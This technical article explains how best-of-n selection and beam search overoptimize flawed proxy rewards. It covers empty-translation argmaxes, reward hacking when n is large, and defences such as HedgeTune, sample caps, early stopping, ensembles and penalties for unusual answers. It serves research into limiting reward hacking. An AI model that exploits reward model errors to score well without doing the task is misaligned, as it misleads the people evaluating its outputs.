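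Collecting new human comparisons between rounds should help with gibberish, because labelers then see the strange text and reject it. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar during reinforcement learning, retraining the reward model 19 times on comparisons that included the current policy's summaries. Labelers preferred the resulting model to one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. But the preferred model was also the one that learned to copy from the source text. New comparisons correct only the flaws that labelers object to, and these labelers favored copying.

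## What happens when a search finds the exact highest-scoring text?

Nobody can score every possible answer with a reward model, so best-of-n experiments stop far short of the argmax, the highest-scoring answer. Machine translation experiments have covered the whole range from a small search budget to the exact argmax. Their proxy reward is the probability the translation model assigns to a translation, and the true reward is the translation's quality. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used models built only for translation, so they are historical results rather than evidence about current systems.

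The usual measure of quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. It penalizes translations that are too short.

### Wider beams, worse translations

Beam search for translation works like the beam search over reasoning steps described above, except that each step adds one token and the score is the probability of the text so far. The program also tries every token in the vocabulary instead of sampling a few candidates. The beam width is the number of partial translations it keeps. A finished translation stays in the beam with its score unchanged, and the search stops when a finished translation has the highest score. A beam width of 1 is called greedy search, and it always takes the most likely next token.

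A wider beam generally finds more probable translations, which in older statistical systems were usually also better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this did not hold for neural models. They tested eight language pairs, and in almost every case quality fell once the beam passed a certain width, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams gave shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its common name.

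Much wider beams reduced translation quality much more. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that a Russian–English system lost more than 20 BLEU points when the beam grew from 10 to 1,000. At that width, 37.3% of its translations contained no words.

### An exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, went all the way to the argmax. Their English–German model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so it had more possible 20-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. They avoided listing them all by using the fact that every token has a probability below 1, so adding a token always makes a translation less probable. The search works as follows:

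1. Run an ordinary beam search and record the probability of its translation as the bound.
2. Build translations one token at a time, trying the end marker first at each position.
3. Abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below the bound, because every continuation would be less probable still.
4. Whenever a finished translation beats the bound, raise the bound to its probability.

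For example, if the bound is 0.001 and a partial translation has a probability of 0.0008, the program can discard it and all its continuations. Once every branch has ended or been discarded, the best finished translation is the most probable of all possible translations. The method is too slow for practical use, but Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on a full test set of 2,169 sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
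|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search gave good translations because it failed to find the empty ones. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

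The problem was worst for sentences longer than 40 tokens, where the highest-scoring text was empty nearly every time. For three other models, which were larger or had different designs, it was empty for 26% to 48% of sentences.

### Why the empty translation wins

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) illustrate how this happens with a Chinese–English model's translations of a headline about a bombing in Thailand. They found the most probable translation overall and at each of several fixed lengths.

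| Translation | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −7.91 | 1 in 2,700 |
| "Four people died" | −9.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| "In Thailand, four people died." | −10.37 | 1 in 32,000 |
| "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | −9.60 | 1 in 15,000 |

The model assigns almost all of its probability to translations that contain words, but spreads it across a huge number of acceptable wordings. The empty translation is a single string, so its probability isn't split, and it can score higher than any one of those wordings.

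Longer sentences divide the probability further. Suppose the most likely token at each position has a probability of 0.7 and the empty translation always has a probability of 0.0005.

| Length of translation | Probability of the best wording | Compared with the empty translation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.028 | 56 times as likely |
| 20 tokens | 0.0008 | 1.6 times as likely |
| 30 tokens | 0.00002 | 22 times less likely |
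| 40 tokens | 0.0000006 | about 800 times less likely |

In the model that Yoshida and colleagues tested, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single full translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne treated the empty translations as a serious fault in the model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad argmax if its training data contains a little noise. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are bad outputs, drawn evenly from a set of ten, and the rest are drawn evenly from N good ones. A bad output becomes the most probable one when

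ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, this takes an ε above one third. For a scientific abstract that could be written in 2^100 good ways, an ε of 10^−29 is enough. A model that learned this distribution perfectly must give its highest probability to a bad output, even though sampling from it would almost never produce one.

Noise can also have the opposite effect. If each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, a sample contains ten errors on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled in any particular way.

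### Correcting for length

The simplest remedy is *length normalization*, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example about Thailand, the 12-token translation then scores above −1, while the empty one stays at −7.91 because the end marker is its only token.

Stahlberg and Byrne extended their exact search to this score. The extended search is much slower, so they report results for only 48.3% of the test set.

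| Search | BLEU, plain probability | BLEU, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam of 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

When the score is corrected for length, the exact highest-scoring text is as good as the text a narrow beam finds. But Koehn and Knowles found that even with length normalization, quality dropped at beam widths beyond about 30 to 50. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* instead adds a fixed reward for each word. After tuning, this reward recovered 22 BLEU points at a beam width of 1,000, although a narrower beam with the same kind of correction was still slightly better.

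Stahlberg and Byrne object that such corrections have no basis in probability theory and often need retuning for each beam width. Banning the empty translation didn't solve the problem. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still far too short.

However, the highest-scoring translation of a fixed length was good. When the exact search had to match the length of the beam search's translation, its BLEU score was also 37.0, and when it had to match the length of the human reference, its score was 37.9. Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that the most probable translations of a given length were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a full sentence, though they could search only up to 12 tokens. The fault in these models' scores therefore mostly affects comparisons between texts of different lengths.

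### The most probable text is not a typical one

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that researchers were wrong to judge a model by its single most probable output, which statisticians call the *mode*. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows why with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But so many sequences have about 70 heads that nearly every run is one of them, and 100 heads in a row almost never happens.

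Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from models translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. An empty translation appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair and the type of text. For those sentences, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in the 1,000 samples. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search usually gave translations that were too short. The model's distribution as a whole was therefore much better than its single most probable translation.

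But single samples always did worse on average than beam search, by up to 14 points on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which draws a set of samples and returns the one that is most similar to the others on average. This is best-of-n with a different score, and an empty translation scores very low because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, the method did better than beam search when translating into Nepali and Sinhala but worse on English–German news.

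### Why a narrow beam works

Their account explains why the mode is bad, but it doesn't explain why a narrow beam, which also looks for probable text, does so well. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, propose that the beam's restriction acts as a second, useful criterion. They define the surprisal of a token as its negative log-probability and prove that greedy search finds the exact argmax of

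log p(y | x) − λ · Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available)²

as λ becomes very large. Wider beams have a similar formula for sets of translations. The penalty discourages any single very surprising token, even if it would lead to a more probable text overall. Meister and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence.

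The empty translation breaks this rule as badly as possible. In the example about Thailand, its one token has a surprisal of 7.91 nats. A narrow beam discards it at the first position because many other first words are more likely. A beam several thousand candidates wide would have to keep it, and it would move up the ranking as the other translations grew longer and less probable.

To test this, Meister and colleagues added penalties for uneven surprisal to the score and ran wider beams on English–French translation. With plain beam search, BLEU fell from 36.4 at a width of 5 to 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500. With every modified score they tried, BLEU stayed above 35 at a width of 500. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because length normalization also prevents most of the decline and has nothing to do with evenness.

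### Do large language models still have this problem?

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response, or mode, of models with seven billion parameters on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original LLaMA model. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for another 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. Prompts with one short factual answer usually had good modes, as one would expect if bad modes arise when probability is divided among many good answers.

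Training on full responses clearly helped, but these models date from 2023 and are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Later work has tested only approximate searches. *Salute the Classic* (2024) suggests that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models. In its main comparison, a version of Llama 2 trained for German–English translation scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam of 5 and 39.2 with low-temperature sampling. But a beam of 5 rarely hurt the older models either, so this comparison provides little evidence about the argmax. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) still describes narrow beams as common practice in translation. For open-ended text, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says developers now use sampling more often.

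Wider beams can also cause failures unrelated to length. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams made multilingual models much more likely to translate into the wrong language. When French-to-German translations came out in French, they were mostly near-copies of the source sentence. Like the empty string, a copy is a bad output with only one version, so it has the same advantage, which length normalization can't remove.

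Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether probability predicts correctness in newer Qwen and Olmo models with up to eight billion parameters. Across different questions, higher-probability answers were often more likely to be correct. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation was negative about as often as it was positive, and the average was positive on only one of six benchmarks, a set of math problems. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same question, so probability is a poor score for it on most of these tasks. This fits the poor results that Dalal and colleagues had with perplexity in reasoning search. Zenn and Geiping used at most 32 samples and beams of up to 3, so they didn't test what happens near the argmax.

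### What carries over to reward models

A weak search can hide a serious fault in the score. A developer who tested the English–German model only with a beam of 10 would have seen good translations and no empty ones, even though the score ranked an empty translation first for half of the sentences. Good results from best-of-64 likewise show that the reward model works on answers that 64 samples can reach, but provide little evidence about its highest-scoring outputs. In the translation experiments, a simple correction for length removed most of the damage, which suggests correcting the score before searching harder.

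Other parts of the translation case don't apply to reward models. A translation model learns how often people write each text, and the best translation need not be the most frequent one, so a bad argmax can be a correct estimate. A reward model learns which answers people prefer, so a perfect one would give its highest score to an excellent answer, and a bad argmax is always an error. The length bias also runs in a different direction, because adding tokens always lowers a text's probability, while reward models often favor longer answers.

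The exact search relies on this steady fall in probability. But a reward model's score can rise or fall with each added token, so a partial answer that scores low may score high once finished, and the program can't safely abandon it.

The two kinds of argmax also differ in how easily sampling reaches them. The mode is the text that the base policy writes most often. If the empty translation has a probability of 1 in 2,700, as in the example about Thailand, 64 samples include it 2% of the time, 1,000 samples 31% of the time and 10,000 samples 97% of the time. Whenever the samples include it, best-of-n with the model's own probability as the score selects it. The argmax of a reward model, by contrast, may be a text that the base policy practically never writes.

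## Can a safe number of samples be chosen in advance?

If quality rises with n and then falls, a developer can avoid the fall by stopping near the peak. This requires only an estimate of where the peak is, with no change to the reward model or the selection procedure. Graded answers give the most reliable estimate, but no estimate holds for budgets larger than the pool of answers used to make it.

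### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares overoptimization to the winner's curse in auctions. The answer with the highest proxy reward is often one that the reward model overrates, just as the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

Their definition covers any selection method with a strength parameter, such as n, where a higher setting raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Inference-time reward hacking* occurs if some setting, which they call the *hacking threshold*, gives a higher average true reward than every setting above it. If the average true reward has a single peak, the threshold is the setting at that peak.

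They also give conditions under which the true reward changes direction at most once as the parameter increases. Raising the parameter must steadily shift probability towards answers with higher proxy rewards, and its effect on an answer's log-probability must increase with the answer's proxy reward. Best-of-n meets both conditions. With at most one turning point, a search for the peak can't get stuck on a lower one.

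However, the theorem requires nothing of the true reward except that it is bounded and not negative, which is too general. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy reward are worth 1, answers in the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and all others are worth nothing. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

It rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 by n = 1,000. As explained earlier, a calibration curve with a single peak rules out such a recovery. With such a curve, a developer can stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps.

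This condition can hold for every prompt and still fail for an average over many prompts. In an example from Gui and colleagues, easy prompts have curves that peak early and hard prompts have curves that peak late, so the average curve can change direction several times.

Khalaf and colleagues turn their theory into a procedure called *HedgeTune*. It needs a set of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward, but not the probabilities that the base policy gave them:

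1. Convert each proxy reward to its quantile u.
2. Estimate the average true reward Q(u) at each quantile.
3. Find the n at which ∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.
4. Round n to a whole number.

The integral is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with n. The factor 1 + n·log u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, because a slightly larger n shifts probability from lower-ranked answers to higher-ranked ones. At n = 64, this quantile is the 98.4th percentile. The expected true reward peaks where the gain above the quantile no longer exceeds the loss below it.

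In the earlier example, the reward model ranks answers perfectly except for the top 0.1%, which are worthless. The equation reduces to n(n + 1) ≈ 999.5, which gives n ≈ 31.1. This rounds to 31, the correct peak. But this assumes that the graded answers include some from the top 0.1%, and a set of 500 contains none about 61% of the time. When that happens, the estimated curve keeps rising and the procedure sets no limit.

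Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, written by the small model Pythia 1.4B. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made it fall as the proxy reward rose. The true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, and HedgeTune found the peak. This shows that the calculation works when the proxy's error has a simple shape and there are many graded answers.

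In a second experiment, which followed the design of Gao and colleagues, the researchers trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, a suitable n kept most of the benefit. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and it was best not to select at all.

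That experiment relied on about ten million gold scores, far more than people could supply. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, using either a language model as a judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The chosen n then protects only against errors that the calibrating model doesn't share with the proxy.

### Drawing the number of samples at random

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which chooses n at random for each prompt. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one answer, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. The average number of samples is μ + 1.

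Averaging best-of-n's density n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives

density at u = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

This is close to the exponential factor e^(cu), which gives the highest average quantile at a given KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the policy with this exponential factor to reach the same average quantile.

Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on ordinary best-of-n, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is never more than about 0.023 nats above the ideal. With eight samples on average, Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence of 1.10 nats and an average quantile of 87.8%, compared with 1.20 nats and 88.9% for best-of-8. Neither can make an answer more than eight times as likely as it is without selection.

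The main practical advantage is that μ doesn't have to be a whole number, so a developer can choose an average of 1.5 samples if best-of-2 already selects too strongly. Khalaf and colleagues describe the method as a way to approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without retraining. The approximation holds when the reward is the quantile or is spread evenly over its range. When raw scores have a long upper tail, the ideal policy weights the top answers differently than this method does.

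Best-of-Poisson can still lead to overoptimization. In the experiment with 60,000 answers, its true reward also rose and then fell as the average number of samples grew, so μ needs calibrating just as n does.

### A cap tested on separate data

An n chosen because it did best on one set of answers will look better on that set than it really is. Gui and colleagues therefore choose a cap on one half of the data and measure its benefit on the other. They applied this rule to each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model described earlier, with about 500 prompts per task:

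1. On the first half, compare the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32.
2. If the top four are at least as accurate on average, keep n = 32.
3. If they are less accurate, use whichever of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 samples gives the highest accuracy on the first half.
4. Measure the accuracy of the chosen n on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

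Across the 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.68. On the six MBPP+ combinations whose top answers were worse than average, it raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points. Those six account for essentially all of the overall gain, since 9.2 × 6/65 is 0.85. The gain was statistically reliable for four of the six after correction for the number of tests.

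Four of these reward models did best at n = 1, where there is no selection, so they shouldn't be used to select answers on that task. A developer could reach the same conclusion by comparing best-of-32 with single answers.

A softer selection rule, which picks at random but favors higher-ranked answers, did about as well as the cap, with a difference within the margin of error. Its strength was also tuned on one half of the data, and it gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six combinations.

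The accuracy of the top four also wasn't much better at finding the problem than ordinary ranking accuracy. Gui and colleagues looked at all 130 halves and found nine where a cap reliably helped on the other half. When one of these nine was compared with one of the remaining halves, it had the riskier top-four result 98.3% of the time and the lower ranking accuracy 97.2% of the time. Nine cases are too few to show which measure is better. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no grading, did worse than chance at 35.5%.

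The result also depends on the choice of four answers. With the top eight, the measure for Eurus-7B turns positive, at 0.3 points above average, so the rule would leave that model at n = 32, well past its best n of 2. The rule only detects top answers that are worse than average, so it can miss a reward model whose accuracy peaks early and then loses only part of its gain.

### Stopping without grading any answers

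*Tail-tension early stopping*, proposed in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, sets a separate budget for each problem and needs no correct answers. It uses only the proxy rewards of the answers drawn so far:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers.
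3. If the group with the lower mean has the larger spread, use both means and spreads to calculate the crossover n* with the formula given earlier.
4. Stop if the number of answers drawn has reached n*. Otherwise draw more, up to the planned budget.
5. Return the answer with the highest score so far.

The minimum of 32 is there because the formula is unreliable for small samples.

Yano and colleagues checked the assumption in the second step against known correct answers. It failed on 11.1% of problems, where incorrect answers had the higher average score and the rule would swap the labels of the two groups. If the incorrect answers also have the larger spread, the rule then keeps sampling while accuracy falls. If the correct answers have the larger spread, it can stop just before accuracy would have recovered. This second case applied to 1.4% of problems. Requiring the two means to differ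 by at least one point reduces that figure to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of problems on which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

These percentages describe the true groups of correct and incorrect answers, but the rule has to infer those groups from unlabeled scores. If 1% of the base policy's answers are correct, 32 samples contain no correct answer 72% of the time. Both fitted groups then consist of wrong answers, so n* is unrelated to correctness. The rule could also fail on a single group with a long tail of low scores, because a mixture would tend to fit a narrow upper group and a wide lower one, which is the pattern that triggers stopping. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that scores that are far from normally distributed, or that lack two clear groups, need further study.

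Even with perfect estimates, n* can be too many samples. In one of the earlier examples, accuracy peaks at a hundredth of n*.

The table shows the results with a planned budget of 8,192 samples. On the "declining" problems, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls.

| Reward model | All problems, full budget | All problems, early stopping | Declining problems, full budget | Declining problems, early stopping | Samples saved |
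|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping used between a fifth and a third fewer samples with almost no loss in overall accuracy. On the declining problems, it recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost after n = 32. A fixed budget of 32 samples would have avoided that loss, but it would have lowered accuracy over all problems by three to six points.

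### Stopping to save computation

Other stopping rules are meant to save compute. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal stopping vs best-of-n for inference time optimization*, stop sampling when the expected improvement in the proxy reward no longer justifies the compute for another sample. Their rules treat a higher score as a better answer, so if the reward model overrates some answers, one of them can score high enough to end the search, and the program returns it. If sampling took no compute, these rules would give no reason to stop, but the rules above still could.

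Yano and colleagues compared their method, tail-tension stopping, with five versions of these rules at the same average number of samples. Accuracy was nearly the same for all methods up to 64 samples. At 1,024, tail-tension stopping reached 33.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best of the others. However, the other rules aren't designed to maximize accuracy.

### Why a pool can't certify a larger budget

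No pool of graded answers can rule out a decline at larger budgets. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve, pool size N and margin of error, there is a second curve that gives the same results up to N, within that margin, but whose expected true reward eventually returns to its own average for unselected answers. The two curves differ only in a very small range at the top of the ranking.

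For example, suppose a reward model works well except on one answer in ten million, a worthless one that it scores above everything else. If true rewards range from 0 to 1, this flaw changes the average true reward of best-of-8,192 by at most 0.0008, too little for any realistic experiment to detect. At 100 million samples, best-of-n returns a worthless answer more than 99.99% of the time.

Even budgets below N can be risky if the pool is small. If none of 10,000 graded answers shows a certain flaw, the flaw could still affect up to about three answers in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the reward model ranks those answers highest, best-of-100 could return a flawed answer 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 26% of the time.

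To draw conclusions about larger budgets, a developer has to assume something about scores nobody has sampled. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of bad answers that score above each level. If the errors are independent of quality, a line that keeps getting steeper suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests exponential ones, and a line that flattens out suggests heavy tails. They couldn't apply this test to their public dataset, because 32 answers per prompt are too few. The test also assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the last answer, and a rare flaw would change that. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that lets the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. It needs no graded answers, but it relies on a theory in which quality never declines.

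Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve past the pool. If the curve has leveled off or turned down, they recommend capping n near that point. If it is still rising, more samples are worth drawing only when they take little compute, because the gains come slowly under normally distributed errors. A cap applies only to the setup that produced it, since a different base policy or a new prompt format can change the best n.

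## Which selection rules reduce exploitation of the reward model?

Capping n limits the damage from a flawed reward model, but it also loses any good answers that would have appeared in a larger sample. The alternative is to keep drawing samples and change the selection rule, which can combine several reward models, pick less greedily, or lower the scores of unusual answers.

### Combining several reward models

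When one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score (worst-case optimization)
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimization)

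The table shows made-up scores from three reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 7, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the good one. The other two rules reject the answer that only one model overrates, but no rule rejects the answer that all three models overrate.

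Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. The base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had seven billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

The experiments used best-of-n with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Gold reward never declined when responses were selected by the ensemble's lowest score or by its mean score minus a variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean alone when labels were noisy. At the largest n, ensembles improved on single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These figures include any decline in the single model's results past their peak, so the gain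 over a single model stopped at its best n would be smaller.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much the reward models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

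Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more mistakes than models from different runs. When one was used to select an answer, others from the same run also tended to overrate that answer, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds were therefore more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which is the kind Coste and colleagues used.

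Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score generally did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Taking the lowest score can also fail because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt. If one reward model scores every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model and the ensemble has no effect. The researchers prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

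Even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too wordy when it was general quality, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same human comparisons, so they could all learn the same misleading cue.

A simple calculation shows the limit. If each of k reward models has an error variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their mean has an error variance of

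ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.6, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.68, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.6.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they identified errors differently. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model that supplied the labels as the truth, so a bias in the labels couldn't count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for undesirable patterns in the outputs.

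Some ensembles need less compute because their members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one reward model and reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, though in reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other versions, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models. None of these designs provides the variety that comes from pretraining each model separately.

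### Picking less greedily

*Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(r/λ)

where r is the proxy reward and λ is a temperature. A low temperature gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random answer.

Suppose the sample contains answers C, D and E to the train question, with proxy rewards of 5, 7 and 9 and true rewards of 7, 10 and 2. The last column shows what the expected true reward would have been if the proxy rewards had been correct.

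| Temperature | Chance of C | Chance of D | Chance of E | Expected true reward | If the proxy were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (best-of-3) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 19% | 31% | 51% | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Very high | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 7.0 |

A higher temperature reduces the damage from the overrated answer, but it also reduces the gain from an accurate reward model. The rule uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish these two situations.

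As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at least when the scores have an upper limit. With heavy-tailed scores, the highest score eventually gets nearly all the weight, and the rule behaves like ordinary best-of-n. Even with scores between 0 and 1, softening may not be enough to prevent exploitation. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested soft best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and found that accuracy typically rose and then fell, as it did with ordinary best-of-n.

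### Penalizing unusual answers

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, so a selector can lower the scores of unusual answers. The obvious measure of unusualness is an answer's probability under the base policy. If a rule always returns one particular answer, its KL divergence from the base policy is that answer's negative log-probability.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) found in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n with a KL penalty usually did no better than ordinary best-of-n. For one question about Broadway actors, the KL divergence of 128 sampled answers ranged from 627 to 5,870. KL divergence also treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated texts.

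Jinnai and colleagues instead reward similarity to the other samples. Their rule returns the answer with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β · (average similarity of y to the n sampled answers)

One rule adds β times each answer's average similarity to the sampled answers to its reward score, then picks the answer with the highest total. Similarity was measured by comparing the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. With β = 0 the rule is best-of-n, and with a very large β it is minimum Bayes risk decoding. Suppose an odd answer scores 1.0 and has an average similarity of 0.4, while a typical one scores 0.8 and has an average similarity of 0.7. The typical answer wins if β is above two thirds.

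The experiments tested the rule on general instructions and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 samples. It beat best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding in a wide range of settings. The proxies were fairly weak, and their rank correlations with the reward model used for evaluation were only 0.32 to 0.40. Because that reward model was also learned, the results don't show how the rule affects correctness.

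*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) objects that comparing every pair of answers becomes impractical as n grows. With the similarity measure that Jinnai and colleagues used, however, comparing each answer with the average embedding gives the same result in n comparisons. A more serious weakness is that if the base policy usually makes the same mistake on a problem, the bonus favors that mistake, as majority voting does.

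Yu, Wu and Block propose *caution*, which penalizes answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model itself:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the base policy to a set of training prompts.
2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal activations at one layer, T(x, y).
3. Train a small network P to predict these activations from the text.
4. At selection time, return the answer with the highest value of r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

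The small network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on other text, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore. Step 3 needs no correct answers or human labels.

The tests used Llama 3.2 3B as the base policy and an OpenAssistant reward model, with up to 512 samples and problems whose correct answers were known. The small network was trained only on problems from the GSM8K training set, so MATH-500 tested it on harder math problems and BigBench-Hard tested it on a new, non-mathematical task. "Peak" is the highest accuracy at any n.

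| Selection by | GSM8K peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500 peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

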